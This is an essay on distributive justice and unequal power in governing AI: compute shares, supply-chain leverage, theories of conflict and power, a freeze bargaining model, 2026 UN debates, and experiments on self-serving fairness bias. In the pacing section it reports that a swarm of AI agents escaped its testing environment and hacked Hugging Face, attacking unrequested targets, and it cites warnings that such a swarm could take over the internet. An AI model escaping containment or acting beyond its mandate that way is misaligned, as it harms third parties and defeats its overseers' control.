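# Distributive Justice and Unequal Power in the Governance of Transformative Technology

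## What is being divided, and between whom?

A transformative technology is one that changes many parts of economic and political life at once, as steam power and electricity did. Distributive justice is the question of how a society, or the world, ought to divide benefits, burdens and opportunities. A transformative technology raises this question because a few states and firms usually control it at first, while it affects nearly everyone.

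Economists use a related term, "general-purpose technology". *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) takes the term's three defining properties from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg (1995). First, such a technology is pervasive, meaning that it performs a basic function people can adapt to very different tasks, as they did when they put the electric motor into factory machinery, trams and refrigerators. Second, it keeps improving, so gains arrive over decades. Third, it prompts further inventions, which make the original more valuable and spread its use. The economists' term describes how a technology develops, while "transformative" describes how much change it brings about, but in practice both apply to much the same technologies: the steam engine, the electric motor, the semiconductor and now AI.

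All three properties make the division harder. A country can decline a single product and lose little, but if it stays out of a pervasive technology, it falls behind in farming, medicine and defence together. Because the technology keeps improving, a fair split of this year's version may be worth little in ten years. Whoever has the technology early also gets a head start on the inventions that follow, and may end up owning those as well.

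### Forceps and seat belts

Two much smaller inventions show how much the outcome can depend on what the owner decides. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, an instrument for delivering a child in a complicated birth. Other doctors could do little in such cases except perform caesarean sections, which were often fatal, or try to break the mother's pubic bone or end the late pregnancy. The family kept the forceps secret for more than three generations to protect its business, carrying them in closed bags and using them under surgical drapes. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn demonstrated and published a similar device he had invented independently, and within a decade forceps were entering standard practice.

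Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt in 1959. It halved the rate of injury in accidents and raised the odds of surviving a serious crash by a third. Volvo filed an open patent, which let other manufacturers use the design without paying royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the belt has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

The contrast is real, but it slightly overstates the case for openness. Volvo could keep selling cars after giving the belt away, whereas the forceps were probably the Chamberlens' main advantage over their rivals. Each invention also does only one job, unlike a general-purpose technology, and a competent workshop could copy it from a drawing, so publishing the design gave others nearly everything they needed. A country that receives the full design of an AI model still needs the chips and electricity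 to run it for its population.

### Four things to divide

"Access to the technology" is too coarse a phrase for what people in these disputes want. A woman whom a Chamberlen attended in 1650 got the benefit of the forceps. She did not get the ability to make or use them, and nor did any other surgeon in London. Disputes over a transformative technology concern at least four separate things:

- material benefits, such as income, better health or cheaper services;
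- the capability itself, meaning the power to build, run and alter the technology without asking anyone;
- exposure to risk, which covers accidents and misuse but also pollution and lost jobs;
- a say in the rules about who may build and use the technology, and on what terms.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on this kind of separation when they defend the claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. They distinguish that claim from any right to a say in governance and from the case for controlling risk, both of which they think are probably sound too. Whether their claim holds depends on theories of who owes what to whom. The separation is useful even to someone who rejects the claim, because an actor can do well on one of the four and badly on another.

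In 1959, carmakers received both the benefit and the capability from Volvo but had no part in the decision. The reverse case is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. To power it quickly, the developer xAI installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval would come faster there, according to *Colossus 2*, a profile by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. People who live near the turbines put up with whatever noise and exhaust they give off, whether or not they ever use a model that runs in Memphis. These residents are citizens of the country with the most AI capability in the world, but that does little for them here.

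Work in poorer countries has a similar split. New America's *Unlocking a Just AI Transition* (2023) described call-centre staff in the Philippines, IT support workers in India and copywriters in Kenya who faced losing their jobs to chatbots, while new jobs labelling training data were tedious, insecure and badly paid. The article argued that societies that build no advanced AI will still feel its effects, so they have a stake in how it is regulated and should have an equal seat in the bodies that govern it. Paying those countries a share of the profits would address a claim to AI's benefits, but it would not give them a say in its governance.

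### The parties

Four kinds of actor recur. The leading states in AI are the United States and China. They account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models (the most capable of their time) in a chart Dror Poleg built from an Epoch AI database with entries up to August 2026.

The remaining states are latecomers, a group that includes countries as different as Germany and Zambia. Many of them want their own capability as well as a share of the proceeds. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, finds that the number of national AI strategies is growing, especially among lower-income economies. It also finds that more governments are pursuing "sovereign AI", meaning domestic control over the computing, data and models they rely on.

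Companies hold most of the AI capacity credited to the leading states. They produced over 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the largest American owners, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. A government can tax, license or restrict the firms in its territory, but those firms may not want what the government wants.

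Publics are the people who use the technology, work beside it or live near it, in leading and latecomer states alike. Many of them are far from being able to use AI. ITU (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 2 billion people are offline. Internet use stands at 93 percent in high-income countries and 32 percent in low-income ones. Lack of network coverage explains only part of this, since 97 percent of the world's population lives within range of at least a 3G network. Price and device ownership also matter. The median mobile data plan costs 6.1 percent of average income in the least developed countries, against a target of 2 percent, and only 57 percent of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone. One person in ten worldwide lives on less than the equivalent of $3 a day.

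### Three kinds of power asymmetry

A power asymmetry is a lasting difference between actors in what they can do, what they can withhold from others, or what rules they can set. Someone who looks only at what the parties can do will misjudge how much power several of them have.

Capability is the easiest to measure. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, compared Colossus 2 with the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, which belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. They identified the site's cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat those units could remove, and from that estimated how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips probably filled the racks. They estimated Horinger's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100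 chips that would have the same output. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much. The 90 percent interval for Horinger is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

Horinger may not be China's largest site. Cottier and Bye name two others that probably match or slightly exceed it. In July, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relayed a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt centre and switched on part of it.

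The size of the American lead also varies greatly with what one counts. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* tracks where AI chips end up, while *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts all data-centre capacity, most of which predates the current demand for AI or serves other purposes.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of one leading AI data centre, 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 1,112,000 | 81,000 | 14 to 1 | Epoch AI; Cottier and Bye |
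| Share of AI computing power received since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| Data-centre capacity of all kinds | 56 GW | over 24 GW | 2.3 to 1 | Everlyn and colleagues |
| Notable AI models produced in 2025 | 59 | 35 | 1.7 to 1 | Stanford HAI |

The gap in the quality of the best models was narrower still. The top American model led by 2.7 percent in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). The gap may widen. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months. One reading is that a state short of chips can still train a few excellent models, but the shortage limits it later, when it wants to run them for hundreds of millions of people or train many at once.

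Power over rules is distributed differently from computing power. The European Union's AI Act is the usual example. Companies that want to sell in the EU have to comply with it, some then apply the same practices everywhere, and other governments borrow from the text, a pattern that scholars call the Brussels Effect. This influence does not come from computing power. The United States has 72 percent of recent AI computing and China has about 10 percent, which leaves about 18 percent for the rest of the world, including the EU.

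In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that countries across Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania end up conforming to frameworks that overlook their priorities. The AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich states, have gained ground without most of these countries taking part. The evidence from Africa is more mixed. The African Union's 2024 strategy shares some wording with the EU's Act but classifies risks differently, with separate headings for environmental harm, such as electronic waste and data centres' demand for water, and for threats to African values. Latecomers can evidently write their own domestic rules, but they have far less influence over the standards that foreign developers build into the systems they import.

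One party depends on another when the other can cut off its supply. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) describes export controls on chips as a centrepiece of American AI policy. The controls also limit China's homegrown alternative, Huawei, which will produce roughly 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia this year. Epoch AI thinks that share could drop to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. But some chips still reach China despite the controls. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power through 2025, though the range around that estimate is very wide.

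The United States is dependent as well. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, although an American expansion began operating in 2025. Epoch AI puts China's exposure to semiconductor supply-chain shocks at 2.7 times the American level, so a break would hurt both countries, China more. Taiwan trains almost none of the frontier models, but it could stop the developers of most of them from getting new hardware.

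Smaller positions of this kind exist throughout the industry. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to chip design, and record which elements each of 47 countries and territories takes part in. Swiss companies supply nine elements, only one of which involves production or operations in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one element, but four involve production or operations in Vietnam, including chip assembly and testing. This difference between ownership and location affects what a government can threaten or offer, since it may have authority over a plant but no influence on the foreign company that owns it, or influence on a company but no authority over its plants abroad.

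Governments often seem not to know which of these positions they hold. In the 117 policy documents behind the report, about a third of all references to the supply chain concern four elements, including public subsidies and standards bodies. A third of the 137 elements do not appear in any document. Liu and Turobov found that in some countries, the positions the government actually holds differ from those its policy names, so a state can enter a negotiation unaware of its strongest advantage.

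## Are these disputes mistakes or conflicts of interest?

A government that does not know which positions it holds in the supply chain is making a mistake that a better map of the chain would correct. Most disagreements over a transformative technology are harder to classify. When two governments oppose each other over a rule, one may have the facts wrong, or both may have them right and want different things. Research and discussion can correct a factual error, but governments that understand each other and still want incompatible things need to bargain.

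### Two diagnoses

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave these diagnoses their current names in *Conflict vs. Mistake* (2018). Mistake theorists think of politics as medicine, where everyone wants society cured but the doctors disagree because the case is complicated. Conflict theorists think of politics as war between groups with opposed interests.

Mistake theorists therefore value debate and expertise, because these help a society find its errors, and they distrust strong feeling. Conflict theorists suspect that long debate helps whoever benefits from the status quo. They ask whom the experts work for, and they count on strong feeling to make people act together. Mistake theorists explain conflict theory as an error, while conflict theorists tend to see mistake theorists as part of the opposing side.

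Alexander leaned towards mistake theory, with doubts, and noted that both camps have crude and careful members. Crude mistake theorists think their opponents are stupid, while careful ones think the question is hard. Crude conflict theorists see their opponents as villains, while careful ones see a clash between worldviews that each make sense. The careful versions are compatible, since a hard question can still divide people who would gain or lose from the answer.

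One reply to Alexander was that people may pick the diagnosis that suits their bargaining position. *Conflict vs. mistake in non-zero-sum games* (2020), a LessWrong post by a contributor writing as Nisan, imagines two players who can both gain by cooperating but must also divide the gain. A player who argues like a mistake theorist proposes to make the total as large as possible and discuss shares afterwards, which makes anyone who objects seem to be throwing away a benefit to all. A player who argues like a conflict theorist refuses to cooperate until they have agreed on the shares. Nisan suggested that players will want to postpone the question of shares if they expect to be in a good position later. Nisan had no model of bargaining to support this intuition, but it fits disputes over technology well. The stronger party loses little by waiting, while the weaker party may lose its only leverage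 if it agrees to wait. Experiments on biased fairness judgements suggest that people often don't realise they are choosing the diagnosis that suits them.

### From class to authority

The idea that politics is a conflict of interests is much older than Alexander's label. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels argued in *The Communist Manifesto* (1848) that all recorded history was a history of class struggle. Factory owners want to pay less for labour and workers want to be paid more, and explaining economics to either side does not change that. In the 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*, Marx argued that a society's productive forces, including its machinery and technical knowledge, grow until the existing property relations hold them back, and that a period of revolution then begins. He and Engels had observed in *The German Ideology* (written in 1845–46) that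 any class seeking to rule has to present its own interest as everyone's.

The German sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf thought ownership was too narrow a basis for explaining conflict. By the time he wrote *Class and Class Conflict in Industrial Society* (1959), salaried managers were running large companies whose scattered shareholders had little control. Dahrendorf traced conflict to authority instead. In any organisation some people give orders and others have to follow them, and the two groups have opposing interests in whether that arrangement continues. His account fits the governance of technology better than Marx's, because many latecomers object to having no part in setting the rules as well as to owning too little.

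Dahrendorf also explained why opposed interests often produce no open conflict. People need leaders, the freedom to organise and a way to communicate before they can act on a shared interest. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson added that many members of a large group do not help it because they gain from its success whether or not they help. Four or five AI companies can therefore coordinate far more easily than a hundred or more latecomer states. When conflict breaks out, Dahrendorf expected it to be more intense if the same people are subordinate in several organisations.

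In *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), the American sociologist Lewis Coser, building on Georg Simmel, argued that conflict often helps a relationship. An open dispute lets each side learn how strong the other is, and it brings out grievances before they accumulate. He thought conflict was most destructive when it concerned the principles on which the relationship rests. Two states that accept each other's right to develop a technology can probably survive a quarrel over licence fees, but a quarrel over whether one may stop the other from developing it is more dangerous.

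### Disputes that never start

Observers see only the disputes that someone managed to start. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that every organisation's rules and habits favour some conflicts and suppress others, which he called the mobilization of bias. For example, a committee of defence officials that decides on chip exports will always discuss missiles but may never discuss foreign hospitals, even if no member is hostile to them. Schattschneider also thought that the size of the audience decides many conflicts, so the losing side in a private quarrel has a reason to draw in bystanders and the winning side would rather keep them out.

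Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz's *Two Faces of Power* (1962) criticised Robert Dahl's method of studying power in New Haven, Connecticut, which was to record whose proposals prevailed when the city made decisions. That method misses people who never make a proposal. Bachrach and Baratz described a professor with a grievance who sits silently through a faculty meeting, perhaps because he expects no support or fears that colleagues will think him disloyal. Nobody outvotes him, so Dahl's method would record nothing. They later used the term "nondecision" for the ways the powerful keep a threatening issue from reaching a vote. A researcher can still look for evidence of such a grievance, because the professor knows he has it and might say so in an interview.

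Steven Lukes distinguished three dimensions of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). The first is winning open decisions, and the second is controlling the agenda. The third is shaping what others believe and want, so that they never form a grievance. Lukes relied on Matthew Crenson's comparison of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana, in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, which U.S. Steel had built and still dominated, did not pass one until 1962. The company hardly campaigned against a law, and Crenson concluded that its reputation for power was enough to keep the issue from coming up.

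The usual objection to the third dimension is that it is hard to test. To show that power has distorted people's wishes, a researcher must know what they would want without it, which nobody can observe directly. Critics such as Nelson Polsby added that countless things fail to happen in any town, so the researcher's own opinions may determine which of these seem to need explaining. Gary is a fairly good case because few people want to breathe smoke. Even there, some residents may have been afraid to speak, and others may have knowingly accepted the smoke in return for jobs.

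The problem is worse with AI. Observers who think the technology very dangerous can say that vendors have talked poor countries into optimism, and those who think the danger exaggerated can say that laboratories have frightened them. One partial test is to watch what people demand once a dominant party's hold weakens, as John Gaventa did for an Appalachian mining valley in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980). If complaints appear quickly, the earlier silence was probably not contentment. This doesn't show whether people had lacked the grievance or had hidden it.

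### A freeze with an agreed risk

A dispute can persist even when nobody is mistaken or deceived. In an invented example, a leader and a latecomer are considering a one-year freeze on developing a technology. Both agree that without the freeze, each faces an expected loss of 10, for instance a 10 percent chance of losing 100. The freeze also stops the latecomer from catching up, which preserves 5 of the leader's advantage but means the latecomer loses 15. The latecomer loses more than the leader keeps because catching up would also have brought better medicine and higher incomes at home.

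| Effect of the freeze | Leader | Latecomer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided | +10 | +10 |
| Change in position | +5 | −15 |
| Total | +15 | −5 |

The leader supports the freeze and the latecomer opposes it. If *r* is the expected loss the freeze avoids, the leader gains *r* + 5 and the latecomer gains *r* − 15. The leader wants the freeze even if the danger is zero, and the latecomer wants it only if *r* is above 15. They disagree at any shared estimate between 0 and 15, so more research would settle the dispute only if it raised the estimate above 15. At 20, for example, the leader gains 25 and the latecomer gains 5, so both support the freeze.

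This gives both sides a motive to argue about facts when their interests conflict. A latecomer that privately believes the figure is 10 may do better by calling the danger imaginary than by admitting it would rather take the risk. The leader has a similar reason to claim the figure is 20.

The terms of the freeze also matter. If it binds only the leader, and only the leader's systems are dangerous, the latecomer avoids the loss of 10 and keeps catching up. The leader may then be the one to object, because its rival gains on it for a year.

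A payment from the leader to the latecomer could also solve the problem. Together the two sides gain 10 from the original freeze, so any payment of more than 5 and less than 15 leaves both better off. The split depends on their bargaining power, and the latecomer has to believe the payment will arrive.

Adding the two totals involves a moral judgement, because it treats one unit as equally important to both sides. If the latecomer is much poorer, one might count each of its units three times. Its loss then weighs 15, the same as the leader's gain, and the freeze has no net benefit. Estimating the danger cannot settle which weighting is right.

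### The argument over pacing AI

The real dispute of September 2026 followed an accident in July, when a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the developer Anthropic, then asked companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, agreeing on limits among companies in democracies, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

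The core of this case is factual, because evidence can show, at least roughly, how fast AI is improving and what a badly behaved swarm could do. The belief that developers owe humanity an attempt to slow down is moral. The interest appears in Amodei's condition that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. At the same time, Anthropic's policy chief called for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), rejected a pause and kept the export controls. In the invented freeze, this plan protects the leader's 5. Supporters who describe AI only as a danger to everyone leave out how a slowdown affects the ranking.

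The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei, perhaps too hastily, of making a case for concentrating power with Anthropic. A leading company gains from a slowdown whether or not the danger is real, so its support for one is weak evidence of the danger, but it is not evidence that the danger is invented. Anthropic also agreed to admit outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, which gives up some of its privacy, though probably not its lead.

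Pakistan's position is the closest to that of the invented latecomer. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the country's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took the calls for a slowdown seriously but told the UN Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he argued that if a few set the pace while restrictions hold others back, existing gaps will widen and a safety agenda could become a strategy of exclusion. This is a factual prediction. Dar also made a moral claim, that a handful of companies or capitals should not decide how to manage risks that everyone bears, which is part of the wider demand for a vote on AI rules.

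A better estimate of the risk would not resolve Dar's objection, because he already accepts that the risk is serious. But his word "gatekeeping" conflates pacing with chip controls. Amodei's limits would apply to frontier developers, and Pakistan has none, so chip controls are more likely to shut it out than pacing is. Pakistan also has an interest in where the talks take place, because it is a founding member of a new AI cooperation organisation that China initiated.

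Nigeria disputed more of the facts. Its government refused to surrender its technological future "to paranoia" and attributed much of the anxiety about AI to distrust between countries (Premium Times, *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)*, 2026). The address compared AI to a knife, which can kill or heal depending on who holds it. The comparison fits deliberate misuse but not the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents chose targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Calling the anxiety "paranoia" also treats a disagreement about evidence as one about temperament. Nigeria has an interest in using AI for health, farming and growth. The address also demanded permanent Security Council seats for Africa and reform of international finance. Dahrendorf expected this kind of overlap between grievances to make a conflict more intense.

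Argentina's president, Javier Milei, argued, mainly on moral grounds, that control over innovation gives some people the power to limit what others can create. He was also advertising Argentina to AI companies. CNN Chile's *Milei promete ante la ONU poca regulación y beneficios fiscales* (2026) reported that he offered them tax benefits and limited liability, and cited the country's minerals, energy and talent. Framing the issue as freedom to create draws attention away from the people an AI agent might harm. If the law limits what a company must pay them, they bear the rest of the loss.

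The United States rejected both the diagnosis and the remedy. President Trump called the existential threat a "hoax" and international oversight a "globalist scheme", and said he would not stifle the technology's growth (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, took a milder tone. He told the Council that worries about control did not justify a pause or new global governance, and that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). This offers them material benefits without a say in the rules. Calling it sharing hides the fact that they would depend on the supplier's continued goodwill.

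The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that speakers in the Council mostly agreed on the danger but disagreed about the response. If the dispute were only a mistake, that agreement should have brought them much closer. The American position also predates the summer's accidents, since the United States opposed the UN's plans at a Council debate in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. New evidence does change some minds, though. Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he changed his view as the models improved.

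A simple conflict theory does not explain these disputes much better. If rank alone determined states' positions, the leading state would want a slowdown and the latecomers would resist it. In fact the United States refused, and 22 leaders, mostly from European latecomers, backed an appeal for binding safety measures. China did not join the appeal, although it does not oppose oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

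Small changes to the freeze example can account for all of this. If a leader expects to extend its lead by 12 over the year, a freeze that spares it 10 leaves it 2 worse off, and a latecomer with no hope of catching up loses little by waiting. But anyone who adjusts the numbers after seeing the positions can explain any outcome this way, so the example doesn't help predict them. Asking what each party would accept would be more informative, because a party that turns down a deal meeting its stated concern probably has another concern. American laboratories could say whether they would support a slowdown that narrowed their country's lead, and Pakistan could say whether guaranteed access would satisfy it.

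Control of the agenda affected which concerns were heard, and where. Speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the presidency of the Security Council, called a meeting there on misuse and loss of control, the laboratories' main worry. The Council can issue binding decisions. Gaps in AI capacity, the latecomers' main worry, are on the programme of a separate UN forum that cannot, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) judged the UN's new AI bodies mostly powerless, though able to set agendas. Pakistan and China still raised exclusion in the Council, where the United States and China can each veto proposals.

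Schattschneider's point that the weaker side seeks a larger audience also holds up fairly well. Dar asked for forums open to every state, while the United States preferred a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. The laboratories are an exception because they are powerful companies that asked for a larger audience. The exception is only partial, since no company can make its rivals slow down and the US president opposed Anthropic and OpenAI.

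Rules can also emerge in forums that few ministers follow. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*, China has recognised that standards bodies do much of the governing when treaties are out of reach. At the ITU's July summit in Geneva, a Chinese state-backed academy led the push on how to evaluate AI systems, and a new group on AI in robots and other machines had Chinese leadership.

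## Do people judge fairness by where they stand?

In the invented freeze, each side knew its own interest and could choose arguments to suit it. Experiments suggest that people's interests also change what they sincerely believe to be fair, a tendency psychologists call self-serving bias.

Self-serving judgements of fairness seldom look like greed. *Behind the veil of ignorance* (Kriss, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2011) describes an early experiment by van Avermaet in which people filled in questionnaires and then divided money between themselves and another participant. Those who had worked twice as long and finished twice as many questionnaires as the other person kept about two-thirds of the money. Those who had worked half as long and finished half as many split it equally. When one person had worked longer and the other had finished more, people in either position tended to keep more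 than half. Paying by hours, paying by output and sharing equally are all respectable principles, and people used whichever one favoured them.

### One lawsuit, two readers

The best-known experiments use a real lawsuit from Texas. A motorcyclist is suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision that nobody else saw. The driver had been drinking earlier in the day, but the evidence conflicts on whether it affected him. Two students take opposite sides and read the same 27 pages of testimony. Each writes down what they think is a fair settlement and guesses what a judge awarded after reading the same file. They then have 30 minutes to agree, and each loses $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they run out of time, the judge's award of $30,560 applies.

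Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, report that eighty undergraduates and eighty law students took part in the first version of the experiment, in 1993. On average, students playing the motorcyclist named a fair settlement $17,709 higher than those playing the driver did, although both were asked what a neutral third party would consider fair. Their guesses at the award were also $14,527 higher. Pairs with a wider gap bargained for longer and failed to settle more often.

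Stubbornness could also explain that link, if stubborn people both overrate their case and refuse to settle. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, tested this by varying when students learned their role. Some learned it before they read the case file, while others read the file and wrote down their judgements first, then learned their role just before bargaining. In the first group 28 percent of pairs failed to settle, against 6 percent in the second. Everyone knew their role by the time they bargained, so the difference must have come from how they had read the evidence. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, summarises the researchers' hypothesis that it is easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards.

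The true effect is probably smaller. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found that early knowledge of the role again reduced settlements, but by much less. Its Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival explanations fit the data, favoured the explanation with no effect. The paper still called the replication a success, which seems generous. It also found that the weight participants gave to each side's legal arguments accounted for whatever effect there was, as one would expect if the bias comes from selective reading.

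### Correcting the forecast but not the verdict

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested a remedy for this bias. The researchers ran the lawsuit with 98 business students and asked half of them to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. Of those pairs, 4 percent failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the others. Listing weaknesses also cut the average gap between the two sides' guesses at the award from more than $20,000 to less than $5,000. In the researchers' earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect; they expected their opponent to show it but thought they were immune.

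This result is encouraging, but it concerns guesses about what a judge would decide. Stark and Milyavsky repeated the exercise with 468 students from twelve American law schools, each acting as a lawyer for one side, and examined their forecasts and their judgments of fairness separately. They raised the dollar amounts in the case by half to account for inflation.

| Gap between the two sides' figures | Without listing weaknesses | After listing weaknesses |
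|---|---|---|
| Predicted award | $8,172 | −$3,065 (no reliable difference) |
| Fair settlement | $16,351 | $15,684 |

Listing weaknesses removed the students' bias in predicting the judge's ruling but barely reduced their bias about what was fair. A student could apparently accept that the judge might rule against the client without changing her mind about what the client deserved. The wording may explain some of this, because Stark and Milyavsky asked what the student would consider fair and dropped the reference to a neutral third party. The students also worked online without supervision, and the study did not include their negotiations. If the finding holds, listing weaknesses may do little to help resolve disputes between states, which often have no judge whose ruling they could learn to predict.

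### Do they mean it?

Someone who names a high figure might only be preparing to bargain. The lawsuit experiments reduce this problem by paying participants for accurate guesses at the award, but the early versions paid only a dollar, and judgements of fairness can't be rewarded for accuracy in the same way. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* provides more direct evidence. Its participants leaned towards the side they were affiliated with even when they had clear incentives to be objective, and their private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests they believed what they said.

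Evidence from real disputes is harder to interpret. Lawyers overrate their own cases, but as Spamann (2024) points out, they also choose which side to work for, so they may have believed in that side before taking the role. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania that found a similar bias in pay negotiations. The two sides disagreed about which neighbouring districts were comparable to their own, but that could reflect either bias or bargaining tactics.

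More information does not necessarily make people less biased about what is fair. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, had people negotiate under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money. The more biased the two sides were about what was fair, the longer the strike lasted. Background information gives each side more material to select from, and in this study it made the bias worse.

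### Who should pay to protect the climate?

Climate talks have the same structure on a much larger scale, because several principles for sharing the cost of cutting emissions are reasonable and each favours different countries. Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2009), in *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, compared four:

- equal emissions per person, which gives each country permits in proportion to its population;
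- equal percentage cuts from current emissions;
- polluter pays, which shares out the cost in proportion to emissions;
- ability to pay, which shares it out in proportion to national income.

They estimated what each rule would cost four negotiating blocs in 2020. In 2004 they had also emailed about 1,500 people involved in climate policy to ask how strongly each bloc would support each rule, and 230 replied.

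| Bloc | Cheapest rule for it | Rule it most often seemed to support strongly |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Polluter pays | Polluter pays (78%) |
| Russia | Equal percentage cuts | Equal percentage cuts (54%) |
| United States | Ability to pay | Equal percentage cuts (61%) |
| G77 (developing countries) and China | Equal emissions per person | Ability to pay (66%) |

The match is exact for two blocs and poor for the other two. In the full statistical analysis, a rule's cost to a bloc predicted how much respondents thought the bloc supported it for the EU, Russia and the United States, but not for the G77 and China. Some of the mismatch may come from the forecasts, which assumed fast growth in poor countries. That growth makes the ability-to-pay rule cheap for Americans by 2020, though it would have cost them far more at 2004 incomes.

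The survey also asked why blocs took the positions they did. Among respondents from the EU, 97 percent thought self-interest played an important role in the position of the G77 and China, compared with 75 percent of respondents from the G77 and China. For the EU's position, the figures were 52 percent among EU respondents and 71 percent among those from the G77 and China. Each group was less likely than the other to see self-interest as important in its own side's position, but most respondents in both groups still did.

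These figures describe what people thought of the blocs' positions, so they cannot distinguish sincere bias from strategic advocacy, as Lange and colleagues acknowledge. Very few respondents lived in Russia or the United States. The survey also does not show whether Chinese and European negotiators disagree because their interests differ or because their cultures have different ideas of fairness.

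To answer that last question, Kriss and colleagues asked 332 American students in Pittsburgh and 292 Chinese students in Beijing to divide a fixed economic sacrifice between two parties. One party was richer but growing slowly, and the other was poorer but growing fast. Some students read that the parties were the United States and China and that the problem was climate change. Others read about Country A and Country B, which had to build a dam to prevent floods, or about two farmers who had to divert a stream. The economic figures were the same in all three versions.

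| Share of the cost for China, or for its disguised equivalent | American students | Chinese students |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 41.7% | 26.3% |
| Country A and Country B | 33.9% | 33.6% |
| Two farmers | 37.9% | 34.8% |

The two groups were 15 points apart when the countries were named, but they nearly agreed when the names and the subject were disguised. If the two cultures had different ideas of fairness, the gap should have remained. Americans who called themselves very patriotic put about 13 points more of the cost on China than other Americans did, while Democrats put roughly 10 points less.

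Disguising the countries changed more than one thing. Students who saw the real names could draw on what they knew about climate change, including which country had emitted more in the past, which many people think matters and the exercise left out. But naming the countries moved the Americans' answers up by 8 points and the Chinese students' answers down by 7. If both groups had known the same facts and weighed them alike, their answers would have moved in the same direction. The students may have learned different facts at home, though. They also weren't negotiators and had nothing to lose if they disagreed.

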